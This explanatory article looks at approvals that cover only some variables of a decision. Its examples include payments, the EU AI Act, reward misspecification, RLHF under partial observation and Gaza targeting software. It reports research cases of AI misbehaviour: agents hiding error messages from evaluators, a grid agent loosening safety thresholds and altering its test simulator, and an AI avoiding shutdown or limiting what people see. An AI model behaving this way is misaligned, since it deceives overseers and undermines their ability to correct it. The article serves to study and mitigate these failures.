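# Human approval of one part of a decision while AI sets the rest

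## What an approval covers and what it leaves open

Many organisations let software prepare a decision and then ask a person to approve it before it takes effect. Lenders do this, as do armies choosing targets and companies running AI agents (AI models that carry out tasks by acting in software or on the web). The approval often covers only part of the decision. The rest comes from the software, from a rule written earlier for all cases, or from a value already in the system.

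Supplier payments are a simple example of this arrangement. When an invoice arrives, software prepares a bank transfer. A manager sees the supplier's name on a screen, recognises a firm that the company does business with, and clicks "approve". The software chooses the amount, date and bank account, and sends the money. The company can truthfully say that a manager approves every payment. But even if the manager is right about the name, the company could pay the supplier ten times what it owes or send the money to a fraudster's account.

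A *decision variable* is any element of a decision that could have come out differently. The payment's variables are its supplier, amount, date and account. The *approval scope* is the set of variables that a person's approval covers in a given case, here only the supplier. An *unreviewed variable* is one whose value takes effect without a person having checked it in that case.

That last definition refers to "any person" because someone other than the manager may also be checking. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as work that an organisation can divide among several people: someone who corrects single outputs as they appear, developers who watch how the system behaves over many cases, and a compliance officer who enforces the rules. If a clerk compares the account number with the supplier's file before the transfer leaves, someone has reviewed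 the account, even if the manager did not. An auditor who samples last quarter's payments may well improve next quarter's, but does not check the account on today's transfer before it goes out.

Whoever designs the approval step decides what an approval covers. EU payment law, for example, ties a payer's approval of an online transfer to a specific amount and payee. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proposes that people who review an agent's action should see its arguments (the values that specify it) as well as the name of the operation.

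Scope is separate from depth, which is how well the person checks each variable the approval covers. The manager might phone the supplier, or might click within half a second. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is a problem of depth. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes an experiment from the journal *Radiology* in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with an AI's suggestions beside them. Their accuracy fell significantly where the suggestion was wrong. Better training or a better screen might help with that, but checking supplier names more carefully will not reveal a wrong account number.

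### A perfect check of one variable in four

Suppose each of the four variables is right in 90% of payments and the errors are independent, so a wrong amount doesn't change the chance of a wrong date. All four are then right in about 66% of payments (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.656).

Now give the manager perfect judgement about suppliers and the power to correct any wrong one. The supplier is right every time, the other three variables are as they were, and 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. A flawless check has raised the share of fully correct payments from 66% to 73%. More than one payment in four still has something wrong with it. (In general, with *n* variables that are each right with probability *p*, and a perfect check of *k* of them, the whole decision is right with probability *p* to the power *n* − *k*.)

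A mediocre check of all four variables does better than this. If the manager corrected half of the errors in each one, every variable would be right 95% of the time and all four would be right in 81% of payments, about the same as with a perfect check of two. This comparison slightly favors the mediocre check because it assumes that the manager is just as careful when there are more variables.

The 66% figure depends on the errors being independent. If they always occur together, as they might when the software has read the wrong invoice, all four variables are right in 90% of payments, and a glance at the supplier's name may reveal that the whole payment is wrong. If the errors never coincide, all four variables are right in 60% of payments, and a perfect check of the supplier raises this to 70%.

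*Beyond Accuracy* (Patel, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a similarly structured task, reading the payee, amount, date and bank from images of synthetic bank cheques. It scored each field by F1, a measure that combines the share of a model's answers that were right with the share of the true values that it found. The best model, a version of the open-weight Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained on about 3,000 such cheques, scored 0.935 on payee, 0.992 on amount, 0.960 on date and 1.000 on bank. The product of those scores is 0.89, which closely matches the 88.9% of the 750 test cheques on which the model got all four fields right, so its errors in different fields seem roughly independent. If they are, a perfect human check of the payee would raise the share of fully correct cheques to about 95%, while a perfect check of the bank would not raise it, because the model already scored 1.000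 on that field.

Multiplying the field scores overestimates how often GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025 that had no training on these cheques, gets a whole record right. The product is 0.65, but GPT-5 got all four fields right on only 41.7% of the cheques. This is probably because the field scores are F1 scores, not plain accuracy. Commercial models in the test tended to list every string on the cheque that resembled a date, and an extra date lowers F1 somewhat but makes the whole record wrong.

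Real paperwork shows the same gap between parts and whole. *RealDocBench* (2026) tests systems with 1,356 questions about 581 documents, and each question required fewer than three answers on average. The leading system got 96.0% of single answers right but only 90.9% of questions entirely right. Most systems scored between 5 and 17 points lower on entire questions than on single answers.

### Where unreviewed values come from

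Software that writes the amount, the date and the account into a transfer may have chosen only one of them.

Suppose a model reads the invoice, works out that the supplier has billed one item twice, and arrives at an amount of 4,310 euros. Software has then set the amount for this case. The date may instead come from a *standing rule*, a value or threshold that people set once for many cases. For example, the finance director decided two years ago that the company would pay every supplier on the thirtieth day, and the software only counts the days. The supplier's record lists two accounts, and because nobody has selected one for this payment, the software uses the one at the top. That account is a *default*, the value that a variable takes when no one chooses it for the case.

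"The AI decided" is accurate only for the amount, and only if the software is an AI model. The EDPS points out that automated decision-making can run on predefined rules with no AI in it. The finance director decided the date, and anyone who objects to it can ask the director why. Probably no one decided the account, which was set by the order in which someone once typed two numbers into a form.

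The difference affects how to respond when a payment goes wrong. A wrong amount is a reason to fix or replace the model, a wrong date is a reason to rewrite the rule, and a wrong account is a reason to require someone to choose the account. Blaming the AI for a wrong date would also understate the finance director's responsibility.

Mixed arrangements are common. A company may let a model set the amount but require anything above 10,000 euros to go to the director. Press reports on Israeli targeting in Gaza describe officers checking who would be targeted while software found where and when. Software can also influence the part that the person reviews. The supplier's name appears on the manager's screen because a program matched the invoice to an entry in a list. The EDPS says that what an operator sees often reflects a series of analytical steps and decisions that the system has already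 made, and it rejects the assumption that a supervising human means there is no automated decision.

### In the loop and on the loop

With a *human in the loop*, as the arrangement is usually called, the system cannot act until a person approves. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts on its own while a person monitors it and can intervene. The manager in the example is in the loop, but would be on the loop if transfers went out at five o'clock unless the manager objected.

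Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, think the metaphor reassures people more than it informs them. They would rather know who is involved, what those people can see, when they can intervene, and whether intervening has any effect. Two recent papers try to replace the metaphor with something exact. Both are relevant to the scope of an approval, though neither was written with it in mind.

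*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses computability theory, the mathematical study of what machines can compute. It treats the software as an oracle machine, a program that follows fixed steps but at certain points sends a question to an outside source, called the oracle, and continues with the answer. Here the oracle is the person. Mathematicians call solving a problem with the help of answers from elsewhere a reduction, and the paper sorts human involvement by the kind of reduction it amounts to.

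Much depends on what counts as a question. Chiodo and colleagues define a *real query* as one where the computation can branch and the branches do not all lead to the same set of possible outputs. The power to halt the machine does not count as a branch. That gives them three set-ups:

- *Trivial monitoring* involves no real queries. The person can stop the machine and otherwise has no influence on what it computes. A route planner works this way if it offers a driver one route to take or leave.
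- *Endpoint action* involves exactly one real query, after which the machine halts and the person's answer is the output (a many-one reduction). The driver picks from several routes.
- *Involved interaction* involves more than one real query, perhaps with no limit fixed beforehand (a Turing reduction). The planner asks when the driver is leaving, what the driver needs to bring and who else is coming, computes between answers, and may end up recommending the train.

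In this scheme, a manager who can only accept or reject a supplier's name is a trivial monitor. Even a manager who carefully examines all four variables gets the same label if they can only accept or reject the payment, because the scheme measures how far a person's answers steer the result, not how much the person checks. Chiodo and colleagues do acknowledge that stopping a machine can be a crucial safety role.

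Suppose instead that the manager picks the supplier from a list, and the software then works out the amount, date and account. Many partial approvals work this way. This is a real query, but it is not an endpoint action, because the machine keeps computing afterwards, and it is not involved interaction, because that takes more than one query. The paper mentions this pattern in an appendix, as "one round of ping-pong", and deliberately leaves it aside to study the extremes.

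In any case, counting the queries would not show how much an approval covers. A single question at the end could let the manager choose among complete payments, with every variable shown, but combining 20 yes-or-no questions into one list would produce 2 to the power 20, or over a million, options. Buyers of such a system might also consider Chiodo and colleagues' point that it is easy to show that a human is in the loop but much harder to verify how much the system will actually require that human to do.

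*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) defines human roles in a decision process by their causal contribution. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default, but the person can prevent, change or override them. Baum and Laux compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch. A mandatory sign-off puts a person in the loop however routine it has become, because the definition does not depend on how carefully the person reviews the decision. Someone who clicks "approve" all day without judgement is therefore in the loop, but Baum and Laux do not regard that person as an overseer.

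Baum and Laux say that whether a person counts as in the loop or on the loop depends on where one draws the boundary of the process. Their example is a car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to step in. The same driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routing. For emergency braking, the driver can only adjust settings in advance, such as the distance at which the brakes trigger, a role that Baum and Laux call anticipatory.

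Whether the manager is in the loop on the payment likewise depends on which process is meant. The manager is in the loop for the payment as a whole, since no money moves without the manager's click, but not for setting the amount, which the software does without the manager ever seeing the figure. Both descriptions are correct, and a company that wants to sound careful will naturally prefer the one about the whole payment. The finance director who set the thirty-day rule has an anticipatory role, provided someone can review how the rule is working and revise it. A choice that no one can revisit during the system's life counts as design in this account, so a default that the vendor hard-wired would not qualify as human involvement.

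### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, specifies the scope of one kind of approval quite precisely. Its Article 14 covers human oversight of systems the Act classes as high-risk, including those used for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example from their faces on camera. Under paragraph 5, as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, an organisation using such a system may not act or make a decision based on an identification until two or more people have each checked the match separately and confirmed it. Those people must be competent, trained and authorised to do this. A recital to the Act, in the copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, attributes this requirement to the serious consequences of an incorrect match, and allows the two people to come from different organisations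 and to include the system's operator.

The two-person check in paragraph 5 is thorough, but it covers only the identification. If each checker missed one false match in ten, independently of the other, only one in a hundred would get past both. The paragraph does not require them to confirm where, when or how forcefully the organisation will act on the match.

The two-person requirement has a broad exception: it does not apply to systems for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. In these fields, a false match can deprive someone of their liberty.

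The rest of Article 14 is broader and less strict. High-risk systems must allow people to oversee them effectively while they are in use, with measures proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The developer may build those measures in or leave them for the user organisation to carry out. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. These powers apply to everything the high-risk system produces, so they could cover a time or a place as well as a name. But outside paragraph 5, the article does not require anyone to check a particular variable in a particular case, and it does not directly cover a value set by a standing rule elsewhere in the organisation.

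Baum and Laux read Article 14 as requiring people on the loop who are genuinely prepared to intervene. They contrast it with Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which concerns decisions based "solely on automated processing" and whose wording a perfunctory human gate might satisfy. Paragraph 5 of Article 14 fits their reading less well, because nobody may act without the two confirmations, which makes it a gate by their own definition.

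These rules do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments published in July 2026, set their start date at 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including remote biometric identification, and at 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems that fall under EU product-safety law. A system on the market before the relevant date is covered only if its design later changes significantly, but providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

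## Why unchecked variables can end up far from what the approver wants

The payment example assumed that software gets each variable wrong one time in ten, whether or not anyone checks it. This is reasonable for a program that misreads invoices, but too generous for one trained or tuned to score well on some measure. Such a program may get a good score by pushing variables that don't count towards the score far in one direction.

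In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), a reply to Jaron Lanier's *The Myth Of AI* on Edge.org, the computer scientist Stuart Russell describes a system that optimises a function of *n* variables when its objective depends on only *k* of them. He writes that the system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and that if people care about one of those variables, they may find the solution highly undesirable.

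*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, points out that the claim that unchecked variables often end up at extreme values isn't obviously true. It probably holds when the objective is to get as much as possible of something, because an unusual value of one variable tends to require unusual values of others. For example, a factory that has to make as many widgets as possible has a use for all the power, land and labour within reach. A system that only has to reach some ordinary value might leave the other variables alone. A factory that has to make a hundred widgets a day can make them in the usual way. But as the post's title suggests, making a hundred with as little variation as possible is also an extreme objective.

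### Variables that share a budget

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out conditions under which leaving something out of the objective does serious damage. In their model, the state of the world has *L* attributes, and a person's utility rises with each of them. A constraint limits which states are possible, so raising any attribute leaves less room to raise the others. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The person gives a robot (the paper's word for any AI agent) a reward that depends on only *J* of the attributes, where *J* is smaller than *L*, and the robot keeps increasing that reward for as long as it can.

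If this process settles, every attribute missing from the reward ends up at its floor. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly and spend the freed budget on a rewarded attribute. This would raise the reward, so the process would not yet have settled.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that an attribute at its floor may be harmless, but their main theorem gives the exact condition for it to be ruinous. For any level of utility, however low, fully optimising any incomplete reward will take the person below that level if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. This holds if and only if, for every level of utility, the possible states that provide at least that much form a compact set. Roughly, this means that a big enough push in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. That tends to be the case when each additional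 unit of an attribute adds less utility, relative to the resources it takes, than the one before.

Suppose, for example, that two attributes, *x* and *y*, share a budget, so that *x* + *y* = 1, and that the true value of a split is ln *x* + ln *y*. Extra *x* is worth less as *x* grows, and the total value falls without limit as either attribute approaches zero. The system earns reward only for *x*.

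| *x* | *y* | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.80 | −1.83 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | −1.39 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | −1.83 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | −2.41 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | −4.62 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | −6.91 |

Someone who starts with *x* at 0.2 will be pleased with the system at first, because the true value rises until it reaches its maximum at an even split. It then falls, returning to its starting value when *x* reaches 0.8, and keeps falling without limit as *y* approaches zero. The reward rises throughout, so an approver who looks only at *x* sees a better number at every step and will be most willing to approve the last row.

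The early improvement happens because, at the starting point, a little more *x* is worth four times as much as the same amount of *y*. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that rewarding only the attributes the person currently cares about most helps near the starting point, provided the robot sacrifices other attributes only where this increases the reward. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under very general conditions, optimizing harder for a stand-in for the real goal either moves true performance in one direction throughout or makes it reverse direction exactly once. Good results in the first month are therefore weak evidence that a system is safe to leave running.

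Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of these four amounts cannot add up to more than 100, so raising one can require lowering another. Well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers reward only revenue and engagement. As the system optimises those two, total utility rises, levels off and then drops. It eventually falls below its starting level whichever two attributes the designers reward. The best possible total is 20, with 5 of each attribute. Fully optimising revenue and engagement gives about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of about 14.

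If *x* and *y* have separate budgets of 0.5 each instead of a shared one, the system will raise *x* to 0.5 and stop. Changing *y* no longer affects the reward, so the system has no incentive to change it. It stays at whatever value a rule, a default or an accident has given it, which may still be a bad one.

In business, variables that look separate often share a budget of money or time. If a company tells purchasing software to find the lowest price and checks nothing else, it will tend to get slow delivery and a short warranty, because these let suppliers charge less.

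### Systems that pursue the reward only in part

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot responds only to its reward. Real models also pick up some of what people want from the rest of their training. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, account for this with a number λ between 0 and 1, which measures how much an agent's behaviour follows the evaluation rather than the aims of the people it works for. If people give some quality the weight *w* and the evaluation gives it the weight *r*, the agent behaves as if the quality's weight were λ*r* + (1 − λ)*w*. If the evaluation leaves the quality out, *r* is 0 and the weight is (1 − λ)*w*.

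The agent has a fixed amount of effort to divide among the qualities. Wang and Huang prove that, for any λ above zero, it puts less effort into the omitted qualities than people would want, as long as every quality gets some effort. The result builds on work by the economists Holmström and Milgrom, who showed in 1991 that workers with several tasks shift their effort towards those their employer can measure.

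Wang and Huang call this distortion inevitable, but it can be small. Applying their weights to the *x* and *y* example, with all the true weights and the reward weight set to 1, gives these results:

- With λ at 0.5, the system chooses *x* = 0.67 and the true value is −1.50, only slightly worse than the best possible −1.39.
- With λ at 0.9, it chooses *x* = 0.91 and the true value is −2.49.
- With λ at 0.99, it chooses *x* = 0.99 and the true value is about −4.6.

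Even a modest concern for the unrewarded variable prevents most of the loss. In practice, the loss depends on how large λ is for a given system and variable, which the theorem doesn't determine. Wang and Huang suggest estimating λ by comparing how an agent behaves with and without evaluation.

They also argue that evaluation covers a smaller share of an agent's behavior as the agent gains tools. Each tool adds at least one thing that can go well or badly, and each pair of tools that interact adds another, such as whether the agent passed the output of one correctly to the other. Ten tools that all interact give 55 things to check, and a hundred give 5,050. An evaluator who adds five checks per tool covers 50 of the 55 but only 500 of the 5,050. But this count treats every item as equally important, and one look at the final result may catch faults in many of them.

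There is some evidence that improving one quality of AI-written code can make another worse. One method that trained models to write more secure code reduced the share of problems they solved at the first attempt from 37.1% to 28.7%. The developers of another security method report that earlier ones often lowered a combined score for safety and correctness by 14% to 54%. Nobody knows how common these losses are, because few studies check for them. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reviewed 124 studies of techniques for improving the quality of AI-written code and found that only 15 measured any quality that the technique was not targeting.

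### What a veto is worth

A veto lets the approver block a proposal, but how well that protects them depends on what happens after they reject it.

Romer and Rosenthal (1978) studied this question for public budgets in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*. In their model, an official they call the agenda setter wants to spend as much as possible and proposes a budget, which voters can only accept or reject. If they reject it, a fallback budget takes effect, which is fixed by law and which the official cannot change. The official therefore proposes the largest budget that a majority will accept over the fallback.

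The same reasoning works in the other direction for a proposer who wants less of something. Suppose a purchasing department proposes how many days the company should wait before paying a supplier, and a manager can only accept or refuse. The department would like to pay at once, after 0 days. The manager would prefer 6 days and dislikes paying early as much as paying late. If the manager refuses, a standing rule has the company pay after 10 days, which is 4 days from the manager's ideal. The manager will accept anything from 2 to 10 days, so the department proposes 2. (At exactly 2 the manager is indifferent, and Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter says yes.)

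The manager has ended up 4 days from the ideal, as far as a refusal would have left them. With a fallback of 8 days, the department could have got the number down only to 4. With a fallback of 12, it could have got the 0 it wanted. The worse the fallback is for the approver, the further from the approver's ideal the proposer can push the outcome and still win approval. Romer and Rosenthal suggested testing this on school districts in Oregon, where the fallback budget was based on what each district had spent in 1916, plus 6% a year. Under their model, a district that had spent little in 1916 could expect to approve larger budgets sixty years later than an otherwise similar district that had spent more.

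So a veto over a visible variable guarantees an outcome that the approver considers no worse than refusal, though not necessarily better, while a veto over a hidden variable guarantees nothing. If the manager sees only the supplier's name, the department can set the delay to 0 days. That is 6 days from the manager's ideal, whereas refusal would have led to a delay of 10 days, which is only 4 days from it. The manager has approved something they would have turned down if they had seen it. A department with different preferences could have set the delay to 100 days and still got the manager's approval.

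In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the setter knows exactly what the voters want, faces a single vote and hears no counter-proposals. A proposer who is unsure of the manager's preferences has to leave a margin for error, and might offer 3 or 4 days. A manager who can replace the proposed number with 6 doesn't need a good fallback. The power to amend is more useful than the power to refuse, but both work only on numbers that the manager can see.

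Managers may have good reasons to keep approving proposals they can't properly judge. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions. In its model, a superior can overrule a subordinate but must spend effort to learn which project is best. A superior who has learned nothing does best to approve the subordinate's proposal, because the two want similar enough things and a project picked blindly would probably be worse.

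Suppose the superior becomes informed in 20% of cases and the subordinate in 90%, independently. The superior's choice then takes effect in 20% of cases and the subordinate's in 72% (0.8 × 0.9), although the superior had the right to decide them all. In the remaining 8%, neither is informed and nothing happens. An overloaded superior becomes informed less often and loses still more control. An approver who is shown only one of four variables is in a similar position on the other three, however diligent they are.

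### Training on what an evaluator can see

Partial views also matter earlier, when developers train a model. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of a model's outputs, and a second model learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the first model to produce outputs that the second rates highly. The people comparing outputs are approvers of a sort, and they may not see everything the model did.

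*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when an evaluator sees only some trace of events, such as a log. The evaluator forms a belief about what probably happened and tends to choose whichever run looks better given that belief. Ordinary RLHF does not account for the difference between what the evaluator sees and what happened, so given enough comparisons, it rewards how good a run looks to the evaluator rather than how good it was.

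They call the amount by which a run looks better than it was its *overestimation error*, and the amount by which it looks worse than it was its *underestimation error*. In each run at least one of the two is zero. They then define two ways in which a *policy* (a rule for choosing actions) can go wrong in comparison with some reference policy:

- *Deceptive inflation* means that the policy has a higher average overestimation error than the reference and looks better to the evaluator.
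- *Overjustification* means that the policy has a lower average underestimation error than the reference and is truly worse. The model has spent something of value on making a good impression.

Neither definition requires intent. A policy can count as deceptive inflation without any plan to deceive, because that definition concerns only the evaluator's errors and the policy's apparent value.

Lang and colleagues prove that if a policy looks best but is not, and the truly best policy does not also look best, then the first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to the second. They assume that the same events always leave the same trace. The result follows mostly from the fact that a policy's apparent value equals its true value plus its average overestimation minus its average underestimation. Suppose the truly best policy is worth 10 but appears to be worth 9, while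 training settles on one that is worth 7 but appears to be worth 9.5. The trained policy is worth 3 less and still looks better, so the evaluator's errors must favour it by more than 3 relative to the best policy, which requires more overestimation, less underestimation or both.

Two simple examples show how each failure arises. In the first, an agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a package for running computations on graphics cards. It can add a command that discards error messages. When the log contains nothing about CUDA, the evaluator cannot tell whether the agent skipped the installation or tried, failed and hid the error. If the evaluator thinks the agent is unlikely to hide errors, training favours hiding them. In the second, the agent has to install NumPy, a Python mathematics library, and a successful installation normally leaves nothing in the log. If the evaluator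 suspects that a missing entry means the agent skipped the installation, training favours long, cluttered logs that the evaluator would rather not read.

Telling evaluators to be more suspicious is therefore not a complete answer, because suspicious evaluators may get clutter instead of the hidden errors that trusting ones get. Lang and colleagues simulated both examples with an artificial evaluator. The points at which the agent's behaviour switched matched their predictions exactly in the CUDA example and in all but four settings of the NumPy one. These simulations test the mathematics in small artificial environments and don't measure how often real models behave this way.

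Lang and colleagues also tried a correction in which the learning process is given what the evaluator saw and believed. It found the best policy in three of four cases where ordinary RLHF had failed, though they attributed one of the three successes to luck. It failed in the fourth case because a successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so no number of comparisons can show how much the evaluator would mind the suppression. More feedback about what people can see does not necessarily help a model learn what they want from the parts they can't see.

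Later work has reduced the problem but not removed it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes training the model that predicts an evaluator's choices on only what the evaluator saw. Ordinarily, that model is given the full record, so it learns to link the evaluator's ratings to events the evaluator never saw. *RLHS* (2025) addresses a related problem, in which people misjudge the later consequences of an interaction. An evaluator could read every word of some advice and still be wrong about what will happen to the person who follows it. The paper proposes collecting feedback after simulating those consequences.

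Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, tested a remedy on language models that use tools. They train a second model, the monitor, to read the agent's entire record and point out deception. A fixed verifier checks the monitor's claims against the record, and each confirmed claim reduces the agent's reward. With a perfect verifier, honesty is the agent's best strategy as long as the expected penalty exceeds what the agent could gain by misleading the evaluator. A fallible verifier also works if the penalties remain large enough and the error in its expected score for a claim is always less than half the smallest gap between the correct scores for a right claim and a wrong one. A right claim then still scores higher on average than a wrong one.

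The experiments tested small models (4 and 8 billion parameters) on role-playing, search-based question answering, and online shopping. The method beat the strongest alternative by 26.0% at reducing deception in role-playing, and by 15.3% and 39.8% at completing the other two tasks without deception. The gains persisted when a weaker model monitored a stronger one, which is encouraging because people will want to supervise models that are more capable than their monitors. But the method has a machine read what the evaluator did not, so it can't help with effects that don't appear in the record.

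### Optimisers and plain error

Most of these results depend on an optimiser, a process that selects for the measured variable. Suppose the system in the *x* and *y* example picks a split at random instead of maximising *x*, with every value of *x* between 0 and 1 equally likely. The average true value is then exactly −2. For someone who cares about both attributes, that is worse than an even split but far better than the −4.62 that results when the system pushes *x* to 0.99.

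The agenda-setter model also depends on the proposer having an aim. If the number of days were random between 0 and 10, the manager would reject anything below 2 and end up 2.4 days from the ideal on average. The department's careful offer left the manager 4 days from it. A veto over a visible variable therefore protects rather well against mistakes, but much less well against a proposer who has studied what the approver will accept.

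*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a more general version of this contrast. It gives conditions under which an agent with a fixed objective that scores only outcomes is safe if its behaviour is random or simple, but brings about a catastrophe if it is sufficiently capable. The paper's example is a coding agent that runs the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. An agent that typed at random would probably never get a change accepted, but the capable agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces outages, and alters the simulator so that its code still passes.

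Marklund and colleagues argue that an objective that is safe for such an agent would have to contain an impractical amount of information about what its designer wants. It would have to specify a safe outcome and a great many alternatives, because the agent probably won't be able to reach any particular outcome. This argument assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of others, except within groups of similar outcomes. Human preferences surely have more pattern than that, so the objective may need much less information. Marklund and colleagues also prove that moderate optimisation of an imperfect objective can beat doing nothing, which fits the rise and fall in the *x* and *y* table.

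Even under optimisation, an error in a reward can help or hurt, depending on its direction as well as its size. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that wrongly giving a mediocre answer a low score can greatly speed up a model's progress towards good answers, because the model no longer lingers on the mediocre one. Wrongly giving a bad answer a mediocre score can slow progress.

The other points also apply to plain error. Chance errors alone produced the many faulty payments in the earlier example. A veto gives no protection against a wrong bank account that nobody sees, whether someone misread it or chose it deliberately. An uninformed superior will rubber-stamp honest mistakes as well as self-serving proposals. Optimisation pushes errors in one direction, so instead of cancelling out over many cases, they accumulate on the side that favours the measured variable.

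Optimisation can move unchecked variables away from what the approver wants even without a trained model. Suppose a company tries twenty versions of its purchasing software and keeps the one whose proposals managers approve most often. Even if each version is a simple set of rules, the company has selected for whatever wins approval, without constraining the variables that managers don't see. A standing rule that someone adjusts every quarter to improve a reported figure can drift in the same way. A default that no one has changed since the software was installed can't drift like this, although it may have been wrong from the start.

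### When an unreviewed variable does no harm

Most unreviewed variables cause no trouble; if they did, offices could not function. Leaving a variable unreviewed is reasonable under three conditions.

An unchecked variable can still end up where the approver wants it if the system shares the approver's aims for that variable. In Wang and Huang's model, this is the case where λ = 0, and it leads to the even split between *x* and *y* without anyone checking *y*. Aghion and Tirole's superior relies on a weaker form of shared aims, since rubber-stamping makes sense only when the subordinate's favourite project is likely to suit the superior too.

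However, shared aims don't make a system transparent or obedient. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) shows that even an assistant whose aims perfectly match a person's can have reasons to limit what that person sees, for their own benefit. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), an AI with the same aims as a fully rational human sometimes avoids being switched off because it has information the human lacks. In these models the person gets a good result, but only because the AI's aims are good. An AI with different aims could behave in ways that look the same from the outside. An organisation that wants to rely on shared aims for a variable needs evidence about that variable, and good results on the variables it already checks are a poor substitute.

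An unreviewed variable is also safe from this pressure if it does not compete with the rewarded one. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) explains that economists call two tasks substitutes when effort on one makes the other harder, and complements when it makes the other easier. If reading invoices more carefully improves both the amount and the date, a reward for correct amounts will improve the dates as well. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell similarly prove that if the robot cannot change the omitted attributes, and the reward values the others as the person does, every gain in reward is an equal gain in true utility.

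When an unchecked variable doesn't compete with the one being rewarded, the AI has no incentive to push it to an extreme, but it can still set it wrongly by mistake. Software rewarded for recording invoice amounts correctly gains nothing by changing the supplier's bank account, but if it misreads one digit of the account number, the money can still go to a stranger.

The remaining condition, that little depends on the variable, covers both mistakes and pressure. Whether a payment leaves on Tuesday or Wednesday rarely matters, so it hardly matters how the software chooses the day. But the condition has to hold for every value the software could choose, including those it has never chosen. A manager who has seen a hundred payments go out within a day of each other may conclude that the date is unimportant, even though the same field would accept a date three years from now.

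## Military targeting in Gaza: checking who while software finds where and when

In an air strike on a person, few variables can safely go unreviewed, because even if the attacker has identified the right person, the place, time and weapon determine who else dies.

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), published in +972 Magazine and Local Call, is a detailed account of strikes in which software supplied many of these values. Abraham interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had all served in the war in Gaza that followed the Hamas-led attack on Israel of 7 October 2023, and had worked with AI that generated targets for assassination.

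The Israeli military (IDF) rejects this account. In a statement last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) calls it "completely false" that its systems select targets autonomously or that it uses them in ways inconsistent with international law. It says that an intelligence analyst identifies every target, an authorised intelligence officer approves it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. It also says that its procedures require an individual assessment of each strike's military advantage and expected harm to civilians.

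The dispute is about *decision support systems*, software that proposes or ranks options while a person formally decides. Lavender rates people. The Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) proposes buildings and other structures as targets, which the IDF says an analyst must then examine independently. "Where's Daddy?" tracks people the army has already marked and alerts an officer when they get home. The IDF did not mention this system in its statement, but Human Rights Watch confirmed in September 2024 that the military was using a tool with that function.

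Abraham's officers mostly described strikes on suspected junior militants in the first weeks of the war. By their account, the variables of such a strike had quite different origins:

| Variable | What set it, by the officers' account |
|---|---|
| Who | Lavender's rating and a threshold that people chose; an officer checked that the target was male |
| Where | A human policy of striking homes; software found the address |
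| When | A software alert that the target was home, with the strike sometimes hours later |
| Weapon | A standing rule: unguided bombs for junior militants |
| Permitted civilian deaths | A standing rule: up to 15 or 20 for each junior militant, with changes over time |
| Expected civilian deaths | A software estimate |
| Target's presence when the bomb fell | Often nothing, because no one checked again |

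### How a person became a target

In Israel's earlier wars in Gaza, according to Abraham, the army bombed only senior commanders in their homes. An officer had to gather evidence on each one and find out where he lived and when he was there. After 7 October, the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target, whatever his rank. That meant tens of thousands of people, far more than officers could research by hand.

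The officers say that Lavender learned the characteristics shared by known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group. It then searched for those characteristics in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, and rated almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, describes a similar machine. The book's examples of incriminating characteristics include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months.

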